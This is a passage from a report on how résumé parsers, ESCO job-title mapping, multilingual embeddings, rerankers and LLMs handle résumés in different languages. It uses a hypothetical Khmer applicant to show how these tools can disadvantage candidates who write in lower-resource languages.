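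Without labelled German CVs, the parser scored 61.5 on German with a free general dictionary and 75.8 with one built from the most frequent words in CVs. It was especially important to include section headings such as *Persönliche Angaben* ("personal information"), because the parser otherwise tended to confuse them with job titles or employers. Although Shakurova and colleagues treated German and Dutch as "low-resource" for the experiment, both are well-supported languages closely related to English. The method would probably do worse in Khmer, which has a different script and far less text for computing the embeddings.

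Retyk, Fabregat and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of these older tests, covering seven languages, in *Résumé Parsing as Hierarchical Sequence Labeling*. They worked at Avature, a recruitment software company whose parser was processing more than 2 million résumés a month. They collected résumés from public job boards and paid native speakers to label them. One version of their parser used word embeddings and hand-designed features, some of which required a separate dictionary for each language. The other used T5, a general language model, or its multilingual version, mT5. The table gives F1 scores for details such as job titles, employers and dates.

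| Language | Labelled résumés | Word embeddings | T5 or mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,196 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| French | 1,044 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 1,023 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Spanish | 846 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| German | 738 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| Portuguese | 628 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Swedish | 519 | 89.1 | 81.2 |

English did not score highest in either version. With word embeddings, Swedish matched English despite having fewer than half as many labelled résumés. A few hundred carefully labelled résumés can apparently be enough in a language that already has good general resources. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the human annotators agreed with one another (a median of 89) only about as well as the parser agreed with the final labels.

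Retyk and colleagues suggest that the Swedish score dropped to 81.2 because mT5 had learned from too little Swedish text. If so, a gap in a general model carried over into hiring software, consistent with the second claim in the chain. The explanation is tentative because the test set included only about 52 Swedish résumés, and the same model identified Swedish sections better than German ones (90.4 against 87.0).

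### Parsing with large language models

LLMs can parse a résumé from written instructions, without labelled examples in its language. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 real résumés from Alibaba's hiring system, some of which mixed Chinese and English. A commercial parser scored 81.7, while Anthropic's Claude 4, working from plain extracted text, scored 91.9. Claude 4's score rose to 95.9 when another program first put the text of multi-column pages in the right order and the LLM handled each type of information separately.

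Claude 4 struggled mainly with long passages. From plain text, it scored 98.6 on dates but 54.8 on job and education descriptions. The full system raised the description score to 85.4, partly by having the model return line numbers and then copying those lines from the original. Many of the errors in Chinese therefore came from page layout and inexact copying more than from misunderstanding the language.

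A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 64.1 with instructions alone and 96.4 after training that drew on 15,500 real and synthetic résumés. It was also about three times as fast as Claude 4. A small, fast model can therefore parse résumés very well when a company has thousands of suitable examples for training, but a developer would have to collect or generate a similar set to do the same for Khmer. Zhu and colleagues don't report separate scores for Chinese and English, so we can't tell whether the model parsed one more accurately than the other.

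Johary and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight LLM from OpenAI, to parse about 400,000 résumés from the public employment service of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Most were in Dutch, with smaller numbers in French and English. The first attempt produced unusable output for 12.6% of the résumés, but retries recovered all of them. On 200 résumés with human labels, the LLM scored 83.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. Different sets of labels for the same résumés agreed at 86.6, so there was little room for improvement. These figures combine the languages, so a poor result in French could go unnoticed in a mostly Dutch average.

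LLMs can still misinterpret a field. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), an LLM asked to extract "Language" from résumés returned the language of the document instead of the languages the candidates spoke. Sophea's record would list Khmer and omit her fluent English, so a recruiter's filter for English speakers would exclude her. Clearer instructions would probably prevent this. Johary and colleagues, for example, asked for a list of languages with a proficiency level for each.

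All eight languages in these parsing tests have plenty of digital text. Current LLMs score well on exams in Swahili and Yoruba, so they could plausibly parse résumés well in some lower-resource languages, but an employer would need tests on résumés in those languages before relying on them.

### Which languages ESCO covers

The European Commission runs the ESCO list and intends it as a "common language" for the labour market that helps people find work across Europe. Each occupation has an identifier that is the same in every language and a set of names in each language that ESCO covers. The French *comptable* and the German *Buchhalter* can therefore lead to the same entry.

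ESCO's 28 languages are the EU's 24 official languages plus Icelandic, Norwegian, Ukrainian and Arabic. Spanish, French, Portuguese and Arabic make ESCO useful well beyond Europe, but it lacks Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Indonesian, Urdu, Japanese, Turkish, Swahili, Khmer and Amharic. Coverage follows European policy more than population or digital resources. Maltese is included, with about half a million speakers, and the European Commission's *ESCO is now available in the Ukrainian language!* presents that translation as part of the EU's help for Ukrainian refugees. The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1*, a minor update from December 2025, adjusted translations and the quality of existing entries.

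An employer can still use ESCO for a résumé in another language by comparing the job title directly with ESCO's English names or by translating it first. The system in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) uses an LLM to turn both vacancies and résumés into English fields. For example, it converts the French title "Conducteur PL" into "heavy goods vehicle driver". "PL" stands for *poids lourd*, literally "heavy weight", so the LLM has to recognize the abbreviations French employers use in job titles. For vacancies, the system also keeps keywords in the original language, which preserves some information that a poor translation might lose.

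### How an unmapped title removes a candidate

Software that maps job titles needs a rule for uncertain matches. Johary and colleagues used a commercial classifier that gives each proposed match a confidence score between 0 and 1. They accepted the best match for a job's title and description if its confidence exceeded 0.45. Otherwise, they tried a standardised title written by the LLM and required a confidence above 0.85. If that also failed, they recorded the occupation as "unknown", which happened to 6.9% of the roughly 2 million jobs in their data. Leaving doubtful cases blank is reasonable in research, but it can harm an applicant.

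Suppose a hiring system applied a similar rule to Sophea's résumé. ESCO has no Khmer names, so the classifier compares her title, គណនេយ្យករ, with the English ones. It correctly proposes "accountant", but with a confidence of only 0.38, and the second attempt also scores too low. The system records her occupation as "unknown". A recruiter then searches for accountants with at least five years' experience. The search checks only the occupation field, not the original résumé, so Sophea doesn't appear in the results. The recruiter sees a normal list of accountants, with no sign that anyone is missing.

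The effect on a whole applicant pool can be large. If 180 accountants apply in English and 20 in Khmer, and the system fails to map 5% of the English titles and 40% of the Khmer ones, the search finds 171 of the English applicants and 12 of the Khmer ones. Khmer résumés made up 10% of the applications but are only 6.6% of the results, even before ranking. Lowering the confidence threshold would recover some of the missing résumés but also assign more wrong occupations. Searching the full text as well would be safer, provided the search works across languages.

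### How accurately software maps titles

The most detailed public results on mapping job titles across languages come from another Avature team's paper, *MELO* (Retyk, Gascó and colleagues, 2024). *MELO* Presents 48 datasets in 21 languages, built from the official occupation lists of 22 European countries and the United States. Experts had already linked the entries in these lists to ESCO, so the correct answers were known. Each European list provides two datasets, with Belgium's Dutch and French lists counted separately. In one, software has to find the right occupation among ESCO's names in the same language, and in the other it searches ESCO's English names. The American list provides the last two datasets, one with English names only and one with names in eight languages.

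The main measure is mean reciprocal rank. Each title scores 1 divided by the rank of its first correct name, so a title whose first correct name is fourth scores 1/4, and the final figure is the average over all titles. Only the first correct name counts, because one is enough to identify the occupation. The table gives selected results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the best of the models overall. The name counts come from slightly different versions of ESCO.

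| Official list | ESCO names in its language | Score, same language | Score, English names |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 33,813 | 0.68 | – |
| France (French) | 15,217 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Belgium (French) | 15,227 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Germany (German) | 19,135 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Austria (German) | 19,782 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Portugal (Portuguese) | 11,671 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Poland (Polish) | 8,879 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
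| Spain (Spanish) | 16,502 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Estonia (Estonian) | 4,956 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Hungary (Hungarian) | 16,923 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 7,506 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Latvia (Latvian) | 9,733 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Romania (Romanian) | 14,833 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 21,082 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Norway (Norwegian) | 7,821 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Lithuania (Lithuanian) | 17,824 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

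The remaining lists, in Croatian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, Italian, Slovak and Slovenian, scored between 0.50 and 0.63 in their own languages.

French titles scored almost four times as high as Lithuanian ones, but much of the difference comes from the job-title lists rather than how well the software understands each language. With the same model and almost the same ESCO names, French titles from France scored 0.87 and those from Belgium 0.58. France's official titles are often worded like ESCO's, and scores were generally higher where the wording was close. Wording that differs can hide a match. For example, the official Dutch-language title *kredietbeoordelaar* ("credit assessor") corresponds to *kredietanalist* in ESCO, but a search for whole words finds no match, even though both contain *krediet*.

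Comparing the two scores for each list is more informative, because the titles and correct occupations stay the same and only the language of ESCO's names changes. Switching to English names lowered the score for 22 of the 23 European lists, and the average score fell by about 0.10. The exception was Norwegian, which had only 96 titles. Scores for older methods fell far more. BM25, which matches whole words, fell from 0.34 to 0.005 for titles from Germany. A method that compares short strings of letters still scored 0.13 on those titles, since German and English share an alphabet and many word parts. It scored less than 0.001 on Bulgarian titles, which use Cyrillic script.

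An applicant whose language is missing from ESCO faces this harder, cross-lingual comparison unless the system translates the title first. We can't infer from the drop in European languages how large the drop would be in Khmer. Retyk and colleagues also left out ambiguous titles and titles with no entry in ESCO, and official titles are tidier than the ones people put on résumés. But the tests used models from 2024 or earlier, without job descriptions or a reranker, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how a good current system would perform.

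ESCO also covers some of its languages better than others. Version 1.0.8 had 33,583 occupation names in English and 4,956 in Estonian. It covered about 3,000 occupations, so each had an average of roughly 11 names in English and fewer than two in Estonian. An everyday synonym for a job title is therefore less likely to be on the list in Estonian than in English.

The number of names doesn't simply follow a language's resources, though. In version 1.0.3, Bulgarian had 21,082 names and German had 19,135. Grammar accounts for some of the variation. For a pesticide sprayer, the Portuguese list has the masculine *pulverizador de pesticidas*, the feminine *pulverizadora de pesticidas* and a third entry that joins the two with a slash. More names don't guarantee better mapping either. Polish had fewer than half as many names as Bulgarian but scored nearly twice as high.

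### Why WorkRB's English and multilingual scores aren't comparable

WorkRB, the set of tests behind the earlier freelancer results, has 13 tasks in up to 28 languages, including MELO. The other tasks include mapping skills to ESCO, listing the skills an occupation needs and finding skills in job advertisements. De Lange and colleagues report the following MAP scores, converted here to a scale from 0 to 1. The first three models ran on the multilingual datasets and the last three on English ones.

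| Task | BM25 (multilingual) | Qwen3-Embed (multilingual) | JobBERT-v3 (multilingual) | ConTeXTMatch (English) | JobBERT-v2 (English) | CurriculumMatch (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find skills for an occupation | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.158 |
| Find occupations for a skill | 0.061 | 0.147 | 0.205 | 0.322 | 0.332 | 0.341 |
| Find similar titles or skills | 0.110 | 0.263 | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.344 |
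| Find candidates | 0.275 | 0.504 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.521 |
| Map job titles to ESCO | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.256 | 0.367 | 0.389 | 0.367 |
| Map skills to ESCO | 0.474 | 0.655 | 0.625 | 0.868 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| Find skills in advertisements | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.275 | 0.473 |
| All tasks | 0.147 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.433 | 0.418 | 0.441 |

The best English model scored 0.441 overall and the best multilingual one 0.298, but the difference of 0.143 can't be attributed to language alone. No model appears in both groups. The English scores come from 12 datasets and the multilingual ones from 271, many of which aren't translations of the English datasets. For mapping job titles, there are 2 English datasets and 72 others, including MELO's difficult cross-lingual ones. The table doesn't show whether the English models scored higher because English is easier for them, because they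 are better models or because their datasets are easier.

The three multilingual models can be compared with one another because they were run on the same tests. JobBERT-v3, trained specifically on job titles, scored twice as high as the general-purpose Qwen3-Embed at mapping titles but did worse at finding candidates. An employer that receives applications in several languages could therefore gain a good deal from choosing the right model for each step. To find out whether the remaining errors are more common in some languages, it would have to run one model on the same job titles in each language. WorkRB's ESCO tasks allow this test in ESCO's 28 languages, but Khmer and Amharic would first need their own lists of occupation names.

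## Why rankings can favour résumés in the language of the vacancy

Even if the parser reads Sophea's Khmer résumé without a mistake and the system finds the right ESCO entry for her title, she still has to rank above most of her competitors, many of whom have written in English, the language of the advertisement. Some ranking software gives those competitors an advantage because it places texts in the query's language higher, regardless of their content. This tendency is called language preference, and in hiring the query is usually the vacancy.

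### Matching words across languages

Word-matching methods such as BM25 lose much of their accuracy when the vacancy and the résumé are in different languages. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, measured this effect using Wikipedia articles. BM25 placed the correct article for an English query among the first ten results 31% of the time when the article was in Spanish, but almost never when it was in Chinese. Spanish shares an alphabet, many names and much Latin vocabulary with English, which probably explains most of the difference.

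A job search that mixes English words into another language can find English advertisements better than one written entirely in English. In *Constraint-Aware Conversational Job Recommendation in Code-Mixed Low-Resource Settings*, Hossain, Siraj and colleagues (2026) tested job searches in Bangladesh with 988 conversations in which someone describes the work they want. Each conversation had an English version and one in Banglish, which is Bengali in Latin letters mixed with English words. The software had to find the right job among 22,410 advertisements, 91% of them entirely in English. BM25, which ranks advertisements by the words they share with the search, put the right job in the first ten for 32% of the Banglish conversations but only 7% of the English ones. People writing Banglish tend to keep English for technical terms, so the few words that match are useful. In an English conversation,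 everyday words probably match thousands of irrelevant advertisements.

Embeddings gave the opposite result, finding the right job for 51% of the English conversations and 36% of the Banglish ones. Hossain and colleagues also combined the two methods with the job seeker's stated preferences, such as salary and location. The combination scored 37% in English and 38% in Banglish, but it closed the gap mainly by doing worse in English than embeddings alone. These searches recommended jobs to people, whereas a screening system ranks people for a job. Still, the results suggest that a word-matching system would find matches in a Khmer résumé if terms like "Excel" and "payroll" were in English, but not if every term were in Khmer.

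### Randstad's multilingual matching model

Randstad, the staffing firm, made an early large-scale attempt to replace word matching with multilingual embeddings. For *conSultantBERT*, Lavi, Medentsiy and Graus (2021) collected 274,407 pairs of a résumé and a vacancy from the firm's records. A pair counted as a match if a recruiter had contacted the candidate, for instance by phone or for an interview, and as a non-match if the recruiter had rejected the candidate without contact. The team added 38,004 random pairs as further non-matches, then trained multilingual BERT on 80% of the pairs to bring the embeddings of matching résumés and vacancies closer together.

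The results were measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen match a higher score than a randomly chosen non-match. Guessing scores 0.5. Word matching scored 0.573 and multilingual BERT without the extra training scored 0.533, so a multilingual model alone was almost no help. With the training, it scored 0.846. Some of the gain did not come from matching across languages, because a vacancy and a suitable résumé describe different things and often share few words even in the same language.

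The model's scores are now of historical interest, and they don't separate English résumés from Dutch ones. The evidence that it worked across languages was a handful of example sentences. Before training, BERT rated sentences as somewhat more similar if they were in the same language. After training, it correctly matched an English sentence about ten years in a warehouse to a Dutch advertisement for a logistics worker. The training data may also have introduced a bias. If Randstad's recruiters had been slower to phone people with English résumés, the model could have learned to rank those résumés lower.

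About 10% of résumés in Randstad's Dutch market were in English. Lavi and colleagues warned that a résumé's language correlates with nationality and can therefore act as a proxy for it. Software that has no information about nationality could still disadvantage foreign applicants by ranking résumés in their languages lower. The researchers wanted the system to recommend candidates regardless of résumé language, unless the job required a particular language.

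The model also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, a limit that would affect some languages more than others. The average résumé had 2,500 tokens, so the model used about 20% of the text. If the same résumé took twice as many tokens in another language, the model would read about 10% of it, or half a page of a five-page résumé instead of one page. Some current tokenisers use roughly ten times as many tokens for Khmer. At that rate, the model would read 2%, which might cover a name, an address and the start of a personal statement. Many newer embedding models accept much longer texts, but Goworek and colleagues still cut every document at 512 tokens in 2025.

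### How an embedding records language

An ideal embedding would represent only what a text means. In practice, it also records which language the text is in, and two texts in the same language get slightly more similar embeddings as a result. A simplified formula shows what this does to a ranking. Suppose that the similarity score, *s*, depends 80% on how well the content matches, *m*, and 20% on whether the languages match, *l*:

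s = 0.8m + 0.2l

Here *l* is 1 if the résumé is in the vacancy language and 0 if it isn't. With an English vacancy and some invented values for *m*, the scores are:

| Résumé | Content match (m) | Language match (l) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea's, in Khmer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| A weaker candidate's, in Khmer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A weaker candidate's, in English | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 |

Sophea correctly ranks above the other applicant who wrote in Khmer, because neither gets the language bonus. But she ranks below an applicant who wrote in English and whose experience fits the job less well. A test that used only Khmer résumés would not detect this error.

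Even a bonus far smaller than 0.2 can affect the ranking. In the English job searches by Hossain and colleagues, the first and tenth results differed in cosine similarity by only 0.018 on average. With scores this close, a bonus of 0.02 could move a text from outside the first ten to near the top.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, measured language preference in a pool of 4,880 short passages, the same 488 in each of ten languages. Every query therefore had ten equally good answers, one per language. For Chinese queries, 97.7% of the wrong results in the first 20 were in Chinese, although Chinese passages made up only 10% of the pool. The model, multilingual-E5, filled the list with irrelevant Chinese passages and left out correct answers in other languages. Chinese was one of the worst cases. The model found 26% of the correct passages in the first 20 results for Chinese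 queries, compared with 72% for English queries.

The size of the preference depends heavily on the model. Goworek and colleagues found that multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 did, even though it was fairly good at finding answers in other languages. Another model, Nomic, returned a nearly even mix of languages. Both studies used general texts in languages with plenty of data, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how strong it would be for Khmer résumés.

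### Thai and English job titles, searched separately and together

The test closest to Sophea's situation comes from Thailand. *Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval* (Laosaengpha, Tativannarat and colleagues, 2025) used data from JobTopGun, a Thai recruitment website where people often switch between Thai and English. Like Khmer, Thai has its own script and doesn't put spaces between words, but far more digital text exists in Thai.

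The test used 4,420 job titles as queries: 2,261 in Thai, 2,103 in English and 56 that mixed the two. For each query, a model had to find synonyms among 16,905 Thai titles and 17,684 English ones. Each model first searched the Thai and English titles separately, then together in one pool. The table gives recall at 10, as a percentage, for two widely used embedding models and one that the researchers retrained.

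| Model | Query | Thai titles only | English titles only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | Thai | 64.0 | 57.8 | 48.6 |
| LaBSE | English | 59.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
| BGE-M3 | Thai | 69.2 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| BGE-M3 | English | 59.1 | 62.1 | 37.0 |
| Retrained model | Thai | 80.2 | 81.2 | 66.8 |
| Retrained model | English | 82.3 | 75.1 | 67.0 |

Pooling lowers recall at 10 even for a perfect model, because it adds correct answers without adding places, so the lower figures in the last column aren't evidence of language preference. If a job title has eight synonyms in each language, a perfect model can fit all eight Thai ones into the first ten results of a Thai-only search, for a recall of 100%. The combined pool has 16 correct answers for the same ten places, so recall can't exceed 63%.

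On the separate searches, BGE-M3 averaged higher scores than LaBSE (65.6 against 60.4 for Thai titles and 64.5 against 61.5 for English ones), but in the combined pool it scored lower (41.6 against 47.5). Both models faced the same limit on recall, so that limit can't explain the reversal. BGE-M3 must have been ranking wrong answers in one language above correct answers in the other. Its first 100 results support this explanation, since they leaned clearly towards the language of the query.

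BGE-M3's initial lead was smaller than those averages suggest. They give equal weight to the three kinds of query, so the 56 mixed-language queries, on which BGE-M3 did especially well, count for a third of the total. When every query counts equally, BGE-M3 leads by only about one point on the separate searches, 61.1 to 60.0. Its deficit in the combined pool doesn't depend on the mixed-language queries, since it trailed LaBSE by 6.5 points on Thai queries and 8.1 on English ones. Someone choosing a model based on the separate searches would have had a slight reason to pick BGE-M3, even though LaBSE did better in the combined pool.

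### A measure of language preference

Laosaengpha and colleagues also proposed a way to express language preference as a single number. For each query, it compares the share of each language among the correct answers, P, with its share among the results the model returned, Q. The formula is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = P(Thai) × ln(P(Thai) / Q(Thai)) + P(English) × ln(P(English) / Q(English))

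The final score is the average of D over all queries. If a model returns the two languages in their true proportions, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and D is 0. Suppose instead that the correct answers are half Thai and half English, but 90% of the results are in Thai and 10% in English. Then:

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

On the job titles, BGE-M3 scored 3.95 and LaBSE 1.96. A smaller model called mUSE scored 1.20, which fell to 0.39 after retraining.

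These scores are useful for ranking the models but not for measuring how much worse one is than another. With a true 50/50 split, a list of 99 results in one language and one in the other gives a D of only 1.61. If all 100 results are in one language, the formula divides by zero and D becomes infinite. Software has to replace the zero with a small number, and D then depends on that number. It is about 2.8 with 0.001 and 6.2 with 0.000001. BGE-M3's average of 3.95 is so high that many of its result lists probably contained only one language, so the scores don't show that its preference is exactly twice as strong as LaBSE's.

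The measure also does not show whether the results are correct or which language they favour. A model that returned random titles in equal numbers from each language would score close to 0, and one that favoured English 90 to 10 would score 0.51, the same as one that favoured Thai 90 to 10. The measure works best alongside recall.

Language preference can also vary with the kind of text. On a list of job skills, BGE-M3 again had a higher divergence than LaBSE, 0.18 against 0.08. But the order reversed on general Thai and English sentences, with 0.06 for BGE-M3 and 0.32 for LaBSE, and also on a question-answering dataset. An employer who chose a model because it handled general text evenly could have chosen the one that treated job titles least evenly.

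### What the TalentCLEF competitions measured

Most published results on cross-lingual hiring tasks come from pools in which every text is in the same language. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes the first TalentCLEF competition, in which teams ranked past applicants' job titles by similarity to the title of a vacancy. The titles came from real applications. Professional linguists translated them from English into Spanish, German and Chinese, so the same correct answers applied in each language. The table gives mean average precision (MAP) for English queries.

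| System | English titles | Spanish titles | German titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| pjmathematician | 0.563 | 0.525 | 0.504 |
| TechWolf (JobBERT-V3) | 0.533 | 0.510 | 0.498 |
| HULAT-UC3M | 0.479 | 0.416 | 0.365 |
| SCaLAR | 0.473 | 0.366 | 0.370 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.408 | 0.335 | 0.345 |

Changing the language of the titles lowered JobBERT-V3's score by 0.02 to 0.04 and SCaLAR's by more than 0.10. Part of the drop may come from the lists themselves, since the Spanish and German lists include separate masculine and feminine forms and are much longer than the English one. The Chinese list is a cleaner comparison because it has exactly as many titles as the English list. JobBERT-V3 scored 0.515 on it with English queries.

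*Multilingual JobBERT for Cross-Lingual Job Title Matching* (Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte, 2025) describes how TechWolf, a Belgian company, trained a model to match job titles across languages. The company began with 5.3 million American job advertisements, each with a title and a list of ESCO skills. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to translate the titles into German, Spanish and Chinese, which brought the total to about 21 million. Training moved the embedding of each title closer to that of its skills. Because all four versions of a title had the same skills, their embeddings also moved closer to one another. On development data, the multilingual model scored only 0.016 lower in English than TechWolf's earlier English-only version.

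Developers could use the same approach for Khmer without finding any Khmer job advertisements, provided a translation model handled Khmer job titles well. If it regularly translated "payroll auditor" as "cashier", the embedding model would learn to treat the two as the same job. Nobody had checked the translations JobBERT-V3 learned from. Decorte and colleagues list human review and better performance in low-resource languages as future work.

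The 2026 competition replaced job titles with whole résumés. The best system did almost as well with Spanish résumés as with English ones, but weaker systems were again more sensitive to language. The team VerbaNex's MAP fell 17%, from 0.558 to 0.461. For both teams, Gasco and colleagues list different submissions for the two tests, so the figures compare each team's best submission on each test rather than one unchanged system.

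The cross-lingual test used only Spanish résumés, so *l* in the formula above was 0 for all of them, and even a large language bonus would have left their order unchanged. The 2025 competition had the same limitation because each list contained titles in one language. The organisers also tested for bias, but not for language preference. They changed gendered names and job titles and checked whether the ranking changed. An audit could do the same with résumé language.

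### Language preference in rerankers

A résumé that is retrieved can still drop in the ranking when a reranker reorders the shortlist. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied reranking in *All Languages Matter*, using questions and Wikipedia passages in 13 languages, including Thai. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages for each question, and a reranker chose the best five. With one popular reranker, most of the five were in English or the language of the question (the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another).

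That could have been reasonable if the best information was usually in those languages. To check, the researchers grouped the 50 passages by language, had an LLM answer the question from each group separately and kept the best answer. This raised one LLM's average score from 48.9 to 63.6, and the best answers came from groups in many different languages. The improvement overstates the harm done by the reranker, because taking the best of several attempts helps even when the passages are no better. But it shows that the reranker passed over useful passages in other languages that had reached the shortlist.

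If a vacancy is in English, a preference for English and a preference for the vacancy's language both favour English résumés. If the vacancy is in Khmer, an applicant with a Khmer résumé could gain from the second preference but lose from the first.

English doesn't always get the best results, however. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (2026) reports how well one model ranked freelancers for clients' project descriptions in several languages. French was the most common language and had average results. Dutch was the rarest but had the best results on most measures, while English did poorly on several. The paper suggests that Dutch did well because the platform had introduced it recently and people had prepared its data more carefully. This suggests that the quality of data can matter more than the amount. The results are grouped by the language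 of the client's description, so they don't show whether freelancers with profiles in that language had an advantage.

### Reducing the preference

Training on translations is the best-supported remedy. In the Thai study, the team retrained mUSE on 209,785 job advertisements using three tasks: matching Thai and English versions of the same job title, deciding whether a description belonged to a title, and sorting titles into 28 fields. The first task alone reduced the divergence from 1.20 to 0.40. The other two barely changed it but helped the model classify occupations. The test favoured the retrained model because its training data also came from JobTopGun, but the model was also much smaller than BGE-M3, with 69 million parameters, about an eighth as many.

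The amount of translated text needed can be modest. Goworek and colleagues trained XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on at most 1,000 pairs of translated sentences for each pair of languages. In a test with English queries and documents in 26 other languages, including Swahili and Tagalog, the share of correct documents among the first 100 results rose from 4% to 65%. The training also made XLM-R much less likely to return documents in the query's language. The same sentences did not improve Nomic, which was already good at the task. Obtaining a thousand translated sentences is feasible for Khmer. However, XLM-R had already learned from ordinary text in all these languages, and the method may achieve less where a model has seen very little.

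A company can also remove some of the language information from embeddings it has already stored. Kim and colleagues trained a second network to break each embedding into many separate features. They identified the features that were active in almost every text in a given language, set those to zero and converted the rest back into an ordinary embedding. For Chinese queries, the share of wrong results that were in Chinese fell from 97.7% to 40.4%. Across the ten languages, the share of correct passages in the first 20 results rose from 50% to 63%, but for Russian queries it rose only from 18% to 20%. The method takes little compute because the original model doesn't have to process the documents again. An employer would still have to check it separately for each language.

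Changing the query seems less promising for a mixed pool. An employer could write the vacancy in both English and Khmer and average the two embeddings. Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, tried this with translated search queries and found that some mixture beat the better of the two single languages in 88 of 105 cases. But when the pool included English documents, English queries alone worked best. They measured overall accuracy, so a mixed query might still treat Khmer résumés more evenly, with some loss of accuracy.

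A simpler option is to rank each language separately and then combine the lists. If 450 people apply in English and 50 in Khmer, and the recruiter has time for 50 résumés, the system could send the recruiter the top 45 in English and the top five in Khmer. A language bonus can't affect who is selected, because résumés compete only with others in the same language. But dividing the places this way makes sense only if suitable candidates are equally common in both groups. If ten of the Khmer applicants were excellent and Sophea ranked sixth among them, the rule would exclude her even if the software had judged every résumé correctly.

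## Large language models: reading résumés in the original or translating them first

Ranking each language separately avoids comparing résumés across languages. Modern LLMs may make this workaround unnecessary by reading Sophea's Khmer résumé directly or translating it into English for the rest of the software. Exam results give this some support, since the best models' scores in Swahili and Yoruba are now within 2% of their English scores. But judging a résumé against a vacancy is a different task from taking an exam, and the closest published test of that task includes no low-resource language.

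### Questions about résumés in five languages

That test comes from *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Avature and a university in Barcelona, assembled 105 pairs of a résumé and a vacancy. They took real documents from public job boards, replaced personal details with placeholders and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the rest so that nobody could trace the originals. Two linguists then wrote 581 questions that a recruiter might ask, with reference answers. About a quarter of the questions, such as whether the candidate meets the basic educational requirements, can be answered from a single passage. The others require several sections of the résumé and vacancy, or some outside knowledge, as with a question about what bioinformatics research would bring to work on document management systems.

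Claude Sonnet 4 translated everything from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Chinese, and native speakers reviewed samples. Nine open-weight models then answered the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded their answers from 0 to 1 against the linguists' answers. A score between 0.6 and 0.9 means an answer is correct but lacks minor details, and a score below 0.3 means it is factually wrong.

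| Model | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Small | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
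| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

All nine models scored highest in English. The average score fell from 0.58 in English to 0.50 in Spanish, 0.47 in German and Italian, and 0.44 in Chinese. The choice of model accounts for much of that drop. An employer who picked the best model for each language would get scores of 0.65 to 0.70 in the other four languages, only 0.03 to 0.08 below the best English score.

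Picking the right model is hard because the better model in one language can be the worse one in another. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.70 in Italian and 0.47 in German, while Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 0.43 in Italian and 0.64 in German. Weak Italian probably doesn't explain the earlier model's 0.43, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 in Italian. The grading may have lowered the score. Claude had to check that each answer was in the language of the question, so a correct answer in English to an Italian question could have lost most of its marks.

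The spread of the scores fits this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B's Italian scores had a standard deviation of 0.38, against 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B. If 39% of its Italian answers scored 0 for being in the wrong language and the rest were as good as Llama 3.3's, the average would be 0.61 × 0.70 = 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.39. Other faults that ruin some answers completely, such as broken formatting, would produce the same pattern. The explanation doesn't fit Gemma 3 4B, whose Spanish scores were low with little spread. Carrino and colleagues leave the cause open and call for further study. The cause matters for hiring because a recruiter who works in English may welcome an answer in English, but an applicant can lose a place if the model misreads their résumé.

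The test has other limits. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the translated résumés may not read like those native speakers write. Claude was also both translator and grader, so if it mistranslated a job title in both the résumé and the model answer, it would probably not detect the mistake when grading.

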